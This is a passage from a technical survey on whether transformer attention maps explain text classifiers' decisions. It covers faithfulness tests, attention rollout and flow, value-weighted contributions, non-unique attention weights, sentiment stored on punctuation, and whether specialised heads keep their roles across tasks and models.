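The test's weakness is that it ignores the size of the change. A word whose removal raises confidence by 0.001 counts as a violation just like one whose removal raises it by 0.3. Still, explanations with many violations could score about as well on other common tests as explanations with none, probably because those tests combine the effects of many words.

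Violations also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to their text classifiers. This suggests that attention maps in deep models could have more violations, but the transformers were tested on questions about images, not on text classification.

### What gradients and LIME add

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that is closer to BERT but still simple enough to analyse exactly. Several heads gather information for [CLS], and an output layer turns each head's result into a score. The model averages these scores and classifies the review as positive if the average is above zero.

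For a single head, you can work out the gradient for token t from the definition of the model:

αₜ [A + (sₜ − s) B]

Here αₜ is the token's attention weight, sₜ is the score its value would give on its own, and s is the head's overall score. A is the change to the token's vector that would raise sₜ fastest, and B is the change that would raise the token's attention score fastest. The first term covers what the head passes on from the token, and the second covers how the head's attention would shift.

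The attention weight is part of the gradient, so the two often agree to some extent, but the attention map leaves out everything in the brackets. With several heads, the gradient averages the whole expression over the heads, so how much each attention weight contributes depends on what its head does with the token. Averaging the attention maps weights all heads equally, even those whose output doesn't affect the prediction.

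LIME explains the same model using only its inputs and outputs, and its estimate of a word's effect can be positive or negative. In one sentiment prediction, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, whether Lopardo and colleagues averaged the heads or took the largest weight from any of them. None of the other methods did. Every method gave "questionable" a large score, but the score was negative only for LIME and one of the gradient methods.

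Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful insights than attention weights alone. Their mathematics shows exactly where the methods differ, but which one is more useful depends on the question. LIME is better suited to testing what would happen without a word, while an attention map is better suited to finding where a head got its information. Real classifiers also have more layers, so their gradients don't reduce to such a short formula.

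### Testing explanations by removing words

Researchers now usually test faithfulness by changing the text itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two standard measures:

- **Comprehensiveness:** how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the highlighted words are removed. A large fall is good.
- **Sufficiency:** how well the prediction survives when only the highlighted words remain. A small fall is good.

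Both have the problem that a review with missing words is unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's confidence may fall because the text is unfamiliar, even if the missing words didn't matter. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires that a faithful explanation's scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, and that the model's training covered that kind of change. Few ordinary classifiers meet the second condition, because they usually aren't trained on texts with missing words.

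A comparison with random words can reveal part of this problem. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) removes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the predicted laws change. Such a check is much more informative if removing random sentences has less effect.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built their evaluation around such comparisons. For each text, it works as follows.

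1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and remove or replace the rest.
2. Calculate how much of the prediction survives: (score for the changed text − score for an empty text) / (score for the full text − score for an empty text).
3. Repeat this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size.
4. Count how many of the random sets the explanation beats. This percentage is the win rate, and 50% is what you would expect by chance.

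In one example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a score of 0.78 for "positive", which is 0.28 higher than the 0.50 for an empty text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, which keeps 79% of that increase (0.22 of 0.28).

They ran the test on seven generative models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English tasks and 500 texts per task. They ran it once by deleting the other tokens and once by replacing them with tokens from other texts. The table shows some of the win rates for attention, averaged over all heads and layers.

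| Model and task | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, long film reviews | 95% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2, inference between sentences | 86% | 43% |
| Mistral, news topics | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-2, long film reviews | 44% | 38% |

Attention can thus be an excellent guide or worse than random, depending on the model, the task and the way of changing the text. For Llama 3.2 on inference, changing the text in a different way reverses the result. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two ways of changing the text and treating any disagreement between them as real uncertainty.

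Their main result is that 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random with the other tokens deleted. But 14 of the 18 came from gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Attention did worse than random in 4 of 28 cases with deletion and in 7 of 28 with replacement. So attention did better than this type of gradient, in contrast to Serrano and Smith's results. The two studies used different gradients, one for the input words and the other for the attention weights, so neither result holds for gradients in general.

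The wording of the prompt also changed the results, with GPT-2's win rate for attention ranging from 43% to 73% across five prompts for the same sentiment task. GPT-2 was also a poor classifier. On inference, which has three possible answers, it was right only 31% to 34% of the time, so the explanations for that task describe what were essentially guesses.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT, and on long film reviews attention was significantly better than random for 33% of texts, compared with 57% for gradients. On the other four datasets, including one of sentences from film reviews, the figure for attention was 0%. These zeros may be misleading, because with 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the researchers applied their usual correction to 500 texts, no text could count as significant unless at least 50 did. They also refer to the model only as BERT-base-uncased,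 the name of the version without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a fine-tuned classifier.

You can also compare attention maps between cases with different outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this for a language model that has been told not to use a particular word. In cases where the model was very likely to use the word, it gave 1.1% of its attention to the word's mention in the instruction when it used the word anyway, and 1.2% when it avoided it. It gave "do not" 0.6% in both cases. Either something other than attention to these words determined the outcome, or averaging over all heads hid a difference in attention.

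### Words that look right to people

An attention map can seem trustworthy when it highlights the words a person would choose. Neely and colleagues suggest having people check whether explanations match their intuitions. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether explanations that match human choices also tend to be faithful, using a dataset in which people had marked the words that justify each inference. For three of the generative models, they compared each explanation's overlap with the marked words against its win rate.

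They found no relationship, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.03 for both attention and gradients. With 350 to 490 texts per comparison, the test could easily have missed a correlation of 0.1, but not a strong one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a tension between the two goals, especially for explanations that show how pairs of text passages interact.

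In this dataset, the explanations that looked most human were no more likely than the others to identify the words the model depended on. Models may still depend on the words people mark, but when an attention map highlights "waste" in a negative review, the match with a reader's own judgement is little evidence that "waste" decided the classification. Deleting the word or replacing it with a neutral one is a better test.

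## What does an attention map leave out?

An attention map leaves out how much information the head takes from each position and which words that information originally came from. Different attention weights can also produce exactly the same output, and models that solve the same task can have very different maps.

### How much each token passes on

To account for the values as well as the weights, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution by the length of the vector it adds to the head's output:

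contribution of token j to token i = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = W_O (W_V x + b_V)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and b_V is a constant that BERT adds to each value. In the invented example of "not a good film", each value is a single number, so its length is its absolute value. "Not" contributes 0.92 and "good" contributes 0.62, although "good" gets more than twice as much attention.

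Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT-base before fine-tuning, using 992 of Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages. As in earlier studies, [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops had high attention weights, but their contributions were generally small. These tokens tended to have a shorter vector f(x) when they received more attention.

| Tokens | Correlation between attention weight and length of f(x) |
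|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

This supports the idea that heads use attention sinks to do nothing. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them short vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). A common word can therefore stand out in an attention map while passing on very little.

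The measure also did better than attention weights at matching each English word to its German counterpart in a German–English translation model. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest contribution gave an error rate of 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for choosing the one with the largest weight.

A vector's length, like an attention weight, has no sign. It also includes parts of the vector that the classifier may never use. Several heads can take opposing information from the same token, so Kobayashi and colleagues measure a whole layer by adding the heads' vectors for that token before taking the length.

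### Vectors that already contain other words

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how quickly the layers of BERT-base mix information from different words, using the model before fine-tuning. They calculated how strongly each vector eⱼ inside the model responds to a small change in the starting vector xᵢ of each input token, then turned the results into shares:

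share of token i in eⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

In 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, averaging 58 tokens each, a token's starting vector contributed a median of 30.6% to its vector after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. This is well above the 1.7% expected if all 58 tokens contributed equally. But in the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the token itself to 30% of the vectors.

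Even so, the original word can usually be recovered from its last-layer vector. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into starting vectors, then picked the closest token in the same text. This method found the right token 93% of the time. Choosing among 58 candidates is much easier than choosing from BERT's whole vocabulary, but the result shows that a vector can hold a lot of context and still identify its word. Labeling a column of a last-layer attention map "good" is therefore reasonable, as long as the reader knows that the vector contains much more than that word.

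Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied the same measure to individual heads, using 1,800 texts of up to 64 tokens. In 90% of heads, the correlation between the attention weights and the shares of the vectors entering the head was above 0.85. The correlation between the attention weights and the shares of the original input tokens was below 0.5 in most heads after only four layers, and the median across heads was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

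An attention map can mislead about which side of a token a head's information comes from. In BERT's early layers, heads attend mostly to preceding tokens, and in later layers mostly to following ones. Traced back to the input, however, the contributions to a late head come about equally from both sides, because the vectors of the following tokens already contain information about the preceding ones.

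The close agreement inside the head is weaker evidence than it looks. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that this kind of gradient, like attention weights, ignores the length of the vectors. The two measures can therefore agree closely even when both overstate how much [SEP] passes on.

Attention shares always add up to 1, so they show where a head's output comes from but not how large that output is. This may also explain an apparent conflict over [SEP]. Pascual and colleagues conclude that BERT stores general context there, while Kobayashi and colleagues find that heads take little from it. Both could be right, because the little that heads take from [SEP] could still be a mixture of the whole text.

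### Tracing attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words, called attention rollout and attention flow. Both usually start by averaging the attention maps of all the heads in a layer. They then allow for the residual stream as follows:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

W is the averaged map and I is the identity matrix, so half of each token's new vector counts as coming from its old one.

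**Rollout** treats the numbers in A as proportions and multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. It resembles Wu and colleagues' tracing method but includes the residual stream.

To see how rollout works, suppose a two-layer model reads "[CLS] not good". In layer 1, "good" puts 0.8 of its attention on "not" and 0.2 on itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, [CLS] puts 0.8 on "good" and 0.2 on itself.

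1. Adjust layer 2. The share of "good" in [CLS] becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and [CLS] keeps 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6.
2. Adjust layer 1 in the same way. The share of "not" in "good" becomes 0.4, and "good" keeps 0.6.
3. Multiply along the paths. "Not" reaches [CLS] only through "good", which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. "Good" gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and [CLS] gets 0.6.

**Flow** treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could travel between [CLS] and each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The path to "not" has two pipes of 0.4, and the path to "good" has pipes of 0.4 and 0.6, so both have a flow of 0.4.

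| Method | [CLS] | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in layer 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Flow | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both methods show that "not" can affect the classification, which can't be seen from the layer 2 map. The flow values add up to more than 1 because the calculation treats each token separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They compared the last layer's scores for [CLS] with gradients and with the effect of blanking out each word. They also tested a DistilBERT fine-tuned for film-review sentiment, comparing its scores with its gradients. The table gives the average rank correlations.

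| Method | Verb task, blanking out words | Verb task, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Tracing helps a lot on the verb task but hardly at all on sentiment, which is closer to ordinary text classification. The sentiment test used only 100 texts. Gradients may also be a poor standard here, since Neely and colleagues found that explanation methods generally disagree with one another on DistilBERT.

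To study a single head, Abnar and Zuidema combine all the heads in the layers below into a rollout, then multiply the head's own map by it. This avoids Wu and colleagues' arbitrary matching of heads by number. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) follow one head number through all the layers. They report useful results but advise caution in interpreting them.

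### What rollout and flow still ignore

Rollout and flow use only attention weights, so they leave out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists these omissions and concludes that rollout scores aren't faithful explanations of the whole model. In the example above, rollout would give "not" 0.16 whether its value was −4, +4 or 0. Rollout also assumes an equal split between the residual stream and the heads for every token in every layer.

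Because rollout ignores the values, it can make attention sinks look more important than they do in a single map. Suppose every token gives half of its attention to [SEP] in layers 6 to 10, which is close to what Clark and colleagues found in BERT, and [SEP] attends only to itself. At each layer, rollout moves a quarter of the attention that is not yet on [SEP] to [SEP]. After five layers, [SEP] has 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of the total, even though its value vectors may contribute very little.

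Biccari and colleagues describe a related effect, using the Dobrushin coefficient to measure how much a rollout map's rows differ. The coefficient is half the total difference between the two most dissimilar rows. It is 0 if all the rows are the same and 1 if two rows have no overlap. When it is small, every row is close to the average row, so the result for [CLS] is nearly the same as for any other token.

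In their models, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. Multiplying many attention maps together can by itself make the rows alike, so the similarity isn't evidence that the model has learned anything. But the profile the rows share can depend on training, and it differed between trained and untrained models.

Calculating flow for all the input tokens at once can give more than one solution. In the example, a total of 0.4 can pass through the vector of "good", and any division of it between the input words "not" and "good" gives the same maximum. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, report that such ties are common in practice. They add a term to the calculation that leaves only one solution, and they also try capacities that combine attention weights with gradients. One version of their method did better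 than existing methods in most of their text classification tests. Metzger and colleagues avoid the ties by calculating the flow for each token separately.

Generative models need a further correction, because their tokens can't attend to later ones, which biases both methods towards the start of the text.

### Sentiment stored on commas

A model can collect information from other words on a token with no relevant meaning of its own, and use it from there. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that generative models store sentiment this way on commas, full stops and some nouns. Tracing attention back to the input can miss this, because it assumes that the information started at the attended words.

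They first looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative text. Five methods found similar directions. They then had Pythia-2.8b, a generative model with 2.8 billion parameters, classify one-sentence film reviews. They kept only reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy before any intervention was 100%.

| Intervention, in every layer | Fall in accuracy | Fall in the score gap between "positive" and "negative" |
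|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction from all tokens | 38 points | 71% |
| Remove it from commas only | 18 points | 18% |
| Replace the whole comma vector with an average one | 19 points | 17% |
| Remove random directions from all tokens | under 1 point | under 1% |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the sentiment direction's effect on accuracy passes through commas (18 of 38 points). The share is about a quarter when measured by the score gap (18 of 71). Both shares are large for tokens that express no sentiment. However, the result doesn't cover reviews without commas or reviews that the model got wrong.

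A single direction may not capture everything about sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the representation also depends on how a text uses sentiment. At the commas in these reviews, though, little besides that direction seems to have mattered, since replacing the entire vector reduced accuracy by only one point more than removing the direction.

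Another experiment used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Some heads attended mainly to the comma after the relevant phrase, such as "John hates parties,". This held when Tigges and colleagues accounted for the length of the value vectors, so these commas weren't just attention sinks.

The researchers compared the commas with the phrases before them by freezing the attention weights and replacing value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences. Replacing only the phrases' vectors reduced the score gap between the two answers by 38%, replacing only the commas' vectors reduced it by 37%, and replacing both reduced it by 75%.

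The model relied more on punctuation when the phrase was further away. With no extra text, changing the full stops after the phrases had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases themselves. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio was 1.15. This could matter for classifying long documents, although these stories were much shorter than most documents.

An attention map alone can't show whether attention to punctuation affects the classification. That attention can be important, or it can have little or no effect, as mostly seems to be the case in BERT.

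### Attending to "a" because of Zambia

Luger and colleagues traced a case in Claude Haiku 3.5 where the attended word has nothing to do with the reason for the attention. The head involved picked out the foreign city in 98% of their 185 sentences about countries and cities. In one real text, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

The text was about a trip to Zambia. When Luger and colleagues broke down the attention score, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The head was again connecting two mismatched places. In the test sentences, a country attended to a city that didn't fit, but here the country was out of place.

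They tested this by changing the country and measuring the attention to "a".

| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low figures for Zambia and Lusaka fit the explanation. But the median for the other countries is far below 0.87, so a mismatch of countries can't be the only reason "Ivory" attends so strongly.

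The Zambia feature reached "a" through another head. Luger and colleagues looked for heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity and the only earlier word connected with the country. They found one in an earlier layer, and it wrote to "a" the same Zambia features that the later head responds to.

If a researcher counted attended words over many texts, this case would be listed under "a", and they would probably dismiss it as noise. Rollout might assign some of the attention to "chikumbuso", but it couldn't show that the information was about Zambia. Finding that required analyzing the features in the vectors, and swapping the countries then confirmed that the place mattered.

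### Different weights, same output

In long texts, a head's attention weights can change without changing its output at all. Brunner and colleagues prove this for a single head in BERT, where each value vector has only 64 numbers. If a text has more than 64 tokens, at least one value vector must be a combination of the others, so different attention weights can produce the same output. This result is stronger than Jain and Wallace's, whose alternative weights kept only the final prediction nearly the same.

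In the one-number example "not a good film", "film" has a value of 0. A mixture of 20% "not" and 80% "good" also has a value of 0, because 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0. Moving 0.05 of the attention from "film" to this mixture adds 0.01 to the weight on "not" and 0.04 to the weight on "good". The weights still add up to 1, and the output is still −0.29.

Since the weights must also add up to 1, the proof requires a text of at least 66 tokens in BERT. With 128 tokens, there are at least 63 independent ways to change the weights. The possible changes are small when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, because no weight can fall below zero.

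Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers. The resulting values can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

Effective attention adds nothing for short reviews, because with 64 tokens or fewer it is normally identical to ordinary attention. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure works for reviews of any length, and it also gives less weight to a vector that is short but not completely cancelled out.

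Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof covers how a head uses its weights but not how it computes them. All the scores come from queries and keys with 64 numbers each, which limits the attention maps a head can produce. A real head may therefore be unable to produce some of Brunner and colleagues' alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof suggests, but can still be non-unique in long texts.

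They propose using smaller keys, which rules out more of the alternative weights, or making the value vectors as long as the token vectors. In a model with 512 numbers per token, the longer value vectors would make the weights unique for texts of up to 512 tokens. On ten text classification datasets, the modified models performed about as well as ordinary ones.

As Wiegreffe and Pinter argued, the existence of alternative weights doesn't make the actual weights false. But it does mean that some differences between light and dark cells in a long text's attention map may have no effect.

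### Different maps for the same task

Models that learn the same task can also have very different attention maps. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with sequences of brackets, where the model has to predict the next bracket. After "[", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]". The obvious method is to attend to the last bracket that is still open.

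In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on sequences like those in training, but most didn't have the expected attention pattern.

Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the second-layer maps on one sequence. They measured the difference between two maps by adding up the squared differences between corresponding weights. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it. For random maps it was 2.85, so the trained models' maps differed from each other nearly as much as random ones.

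Attention can even be uniform. Suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, and the second layer gives each opening bracket a value that its matching closing bracket cancels. With equal attention weights, every matched pair sums to zero, leaving only the unclosed brackets. The feed-forward network can then pick out the deepest one. In practice, models with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy.

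Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Provided that every bracket contributes something, such a model must make the contributions of matching brackets cancel out to predict perfectly at any length. Many attention patterns meet this condition. The proof that the condition is also sufficient uses a particular construction, in which a powerful feed-forward network performs much of the computation that a reader might attribute to attention.

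How much the attention maps vary depends on the model's design. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to provide the type and depth of each bracket, the average difference between maps fell from above 2 to 0.24. The models with varied maps also did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't learned a fully general method.

Text classifiers may vary less than these models. Wiegreffe and Pinter's maps were fairly stable on film-review sentences, and fine-tuned copies of BERT usually start from the same pretrained weights. Wen and colleagues' results don't show how much the maps of a particular kind of text classifier vary, but a researcher can find out by training several copies and comparing their maps.

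## Do specialised heads keep their role on other tasks and in other models?

Some heads keep their role on other tasks, but the best evidence is for heads with very general roles, such as recognising which words could be answers. Heads that favour the right answer over the wrong ones vary much more between tasks. Different models often contain heads with similar roles, but training the same classifier again can change which heads it depends on.

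### Four claims and how to test them

Suppose a head in a film-review classifier favours negative words. Saying that this role transfers could mean any of four things.

| Claim: the role holds... | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| on new texts of the same task | Other film reviews | Choose the head on one part of the data and measure it on another |
| in another domain | Reviews of kitchen appliances | Keep the classifier and the labels, change the source of the texts, and recalculate the share expected by chance |
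| on another task | Detecting insults | Measure the same head in a second classifier fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, or in a generative model with a different prompt |
| in another trained model | A classifier with a different random seed, or a different model family | Search the second model for a head that behaves in the same way |

The neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied had themes that looked clear on each dataset but differed between datasets. A role can therefore hold on new texts and still fail in another domain, so evidence that it holds on new texts is little evidence that it will hold elsewhere.

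Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same BERT start with identical heads, so it makes sense to compare head 3 in layer 10 across the two. But a role they share may just be left over from pretraining. In models pretrained separately, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their matrices, leaves the model's output unchanged.

Whether a head keeps its role also depends on what "role" means. On the second task, a head might attend to the same words but pass on different information, or pass on the same information without affecting the category the model chooses. The same attention pattern can also appear in two tasks without a shared head. Wu and colleagues found extra attention to emotional words in two tasks, but used a separately trained model for each.

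Studies often select the top heads for each of two tasks and count how many appear in both lists. If a model has N heads and each list contains K of them, two random lists share K²/N heads on average. For lists of 80 heads from a model with 1,024, that average is 6.25.

### Removing heads in two domains

Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from an English–French translation model and from a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most removals made little difference. Of the 96 translation heads that process the source sentence, only eight significantly changed the translation score when removed (p < 0.01), and four of those removals improved it. With 96 tests at that level, about one false positive would be expected.

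To remove many heads together, they ranked them by an importance score:

I = average over texts of |∂L/∂ξ|

Here L is the model's error on a text, and ξ is a variable that multiplies the head's output and is normally 1. Taking the absolute value stops texts on which the head helps from cancelling those on which it does harm. When the lowest-ranked heads were removed first, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without performing noticeably worse. Beyond that, performance fell sharply, so many heads that seem dispensable individually cannot all be removed together. A head may therefore keep its role on a new task even if removing it there has no effect, because other heads can do the same job.

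They also tested whether heads chosen on one set of texts work on new ones. In one layer of BERT at a time, they kept only the head that had done best on separate examples. Accuracy on the validation data didn't change significantly for any of the 12 layers. In the translation model, the same was true of half the layers. This doesn't show that the chosen heads were special, because a different head in the same layer might have worked just as well.

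Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head removals on a second dataset from another domain. For BERT, this dataset consisted of sentence pairs from kinds of text absent from its training data. In both models, the effects of removing a head correlated above 0.5 between the two domains, and heads with a large effect in one domain tended to have a similar effect in the other. Michel and colleagues suggest that the most important heads are "universally" important.

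That goes further than the evidence, since both datasets pose the same task with the same labels. A correlation of 0.5 also means the effects in one domain account for only a quarter of the variation in the other, although some of the remaining variation may be noise. The experiment measured only how much each head mattered, so a head could be important in both domains for different reasons.

### Training the same classifier five times

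In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base five times on each of nine GLUE tasks, starting each run with the same pretrained weights but a different random output layer. They then extended Michel and colleagues' importance score to the feed-forward networks and removed the lowest-scoring parts for as long as the classifier kept at least 90% of its original performance.

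If heads survived because of what they had learned about language in pretraining, mostly the same ones should survive in every run. Prasanna and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task. If half the heads survived each run, two runs would agree on 50% of heads by chance, and on 58% to 66% with kappas in this range.

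The importance scores help explain this. At any stage, most heads had low scores, so removing almost any one of them would have had a similarly small effect on the classifier. The heads may therefore have behaved much the same in all five runs. If three heads track negations and the classifier needs only one, small differences in the scores can determine which one is kept.

Further training also made many different selections work. When the researchers reset the surviving parts to their pretrained weights and fine-tuned them again, random selections of the same size mostly did about as well. Even selections made up mainly of pruned parts averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks, compared with 0.52 for similar-sized parts of a BERT with random weights. Useful information from pretraining is evidently spread widely through the model.

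For each task, some heads survived in all five runs. Networks containing only these heads and the feed-forward networks that always survived had about 10% to 26% of BERT's weights on most tasks, and scored about 10 points lower than the full model on average.

Prasanna and colleagues also checked whether the surviving heads had meaningful attention maps, using Kovaleva and colleagues' pattern types. They concluded that meaningful patterns don't explain why these heads do well. On QNLI, the most important heads tended to be in the early and middle layers, whereas fine-tuning changes attention most in the last layers. A head can therefore matter for a task even if fine-tuning changed it little.

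These results make it risky to describe a head as important for sentiment after training only one classifier.

### Recognising the possible answers

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) tested transfer between classification tasks more directly, using generative models. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, they gave models prompts containing eight labelled examples followed by a new text. To answer correctly, a model has to recognise that the answer should be one of the labels, such as "positive" or "negative", and then choose the right one. Yang and colleagues call these task recognition and task learning, and score each head on both.

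Let a be the head's output at the last token of the prompt. Each label y has a vector u_y, and the model favours a label more strongly when the internal vector at that token points further along u_y. The scores are

recognition = ‖Pa‖

learning = average over wrong labels y of a·(u_correct − u_y) / ‖Pa‖

where Pa is the part of the output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors.

In an invented example, the vector for "positive" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and the right answer is "positive". A head that outputs (3, 3, 1) has a recognition score of 4.2 but a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that outputs (1, −1, 4) has a recognition score of 1.4, and its learning score is also 1.4 because it promotes the right label over the wrong one.

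In Llama 3 8B, removing the 3% of heads with the highest recognition scores, about 30 heads, reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads lowered that share by only about 10% but reduced accuracy by about 30%. Both results are averages over seven datasets.

The recognition heads for different datasets overlapped much more than the learning heads did. To test transfer directly, Yang and colleagues identified recognition heads using film-review sentences from SST-2, removed those heads, and tested the model on six other datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy fell to near zero on another set of film reviews (MR) and on two tests of whether one text follows from another (RTE and CB). Accuracy fell less on SNLI, which also tests whether one text follows from another, and on TREC, which contains questions sorted by the kind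 of answer they need.

Guessing between two labels would give an accuracy of about 50%, so an accuracy near zero means that the model no longer answered with a label. RTE uses "true" and "false" as labels, so the role of these heads isn't limited to the words "positive" and "negative".

The heads' role does not always carry over. When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with digits, removing recognition heads found with the original labels had little effect. In Yi-34B, removing the SST-2 heads strongly affected SNLI but not MR, even though MR, like SST-2, is a film-review task. The effects were generally weaker in two Qwen models than in the Llama models.

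Fine-tuned classifiers don't need recognition heads of this kind, because their output layer can produce only the task's categories. A head that separates positive from negative reviews is more like the learning heads, which were the ones that varied between datasets. Another experiment used prompts that combined two tasks, naming a country's capital and giving the opposite of a word. Removing the learning heads for one task barely affected the other, while removing the recognition heads for either task affected both.

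Recognition heads also overlap with induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. This makes sense because induction heads can find the labels in the examples without working out which label fits the new text.

### Heads chosen by the words they write

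*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) identifies heads by comparing their outputs on many texts with the vectors that the model uses to predict words.

1. Find the word whose vector best matches the head's outputs across all the texts.
2. Use the words found so far to approximate the outputs, and subtract the approximation.
3. Repeat with what remains, usually up to 50 times.

In Mistral-7B, some of the word lists this produced had a clear theme. One head's top words were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English", and another's were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". To find heads for a chosen concept, Basile and colleagues restrict the vocabulary to a list of relevant words and rank the heads by how much of the variation in each head's output these words explain.

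Two experiments used only text. In the first, the researchers chose heads for country names using one set of quiz questions and tested them on another. Reversing the sign of eight heads' outputs (0.8% of all heads) noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer was a country, while performance on other questions declined more gradually. This is good evidence that the heads keep their role on new questions of the same kind.

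In their second experiment, Basile and colleagues looked for heads involved in writing offensive text. The table shows how the number of toxic responses changed when they reversed the outputs of 32 heads.

| Dataset | Chosen heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts taken from the web | −34% | +13% |
| Prompts written to provoke toxic answers | −51% | −5% |

Toxic words that Basile and colleagues hadn't used to choose the heads also became less common, by 28% and 44%, so the heads affect more than the words on the list. However, neither experiment tests whether heads chosen on one text dataset have the same effect on another.

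Basile and colleagues did run that test on images, with a model that answers questions about pictures. Datasets with similar content shared more of their top 16 heads, and reversing heads chosen on one dataset reduced accuracy on another more when the two were similar. This was clearest for two datasets of digits and two of aerial and satellite images. Some of the overlap between the digit datasets probably arose because the researchers used category names to choose the heads, and both datasets have the same ten categories. The drop in accuracy is better evidence because sharing category names doesn't guarantee it.

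Heads chosen for digits also mattered for recognising traffic signs, and the researchers suggest that these heads recognise numbers in general. But accuracy on traffic signs was easy to disrupt. Reversing eight heads chosen by a simpler method cut it by about half, so a large drop on this task is less informative than on the others.

### Transfer between related meanings

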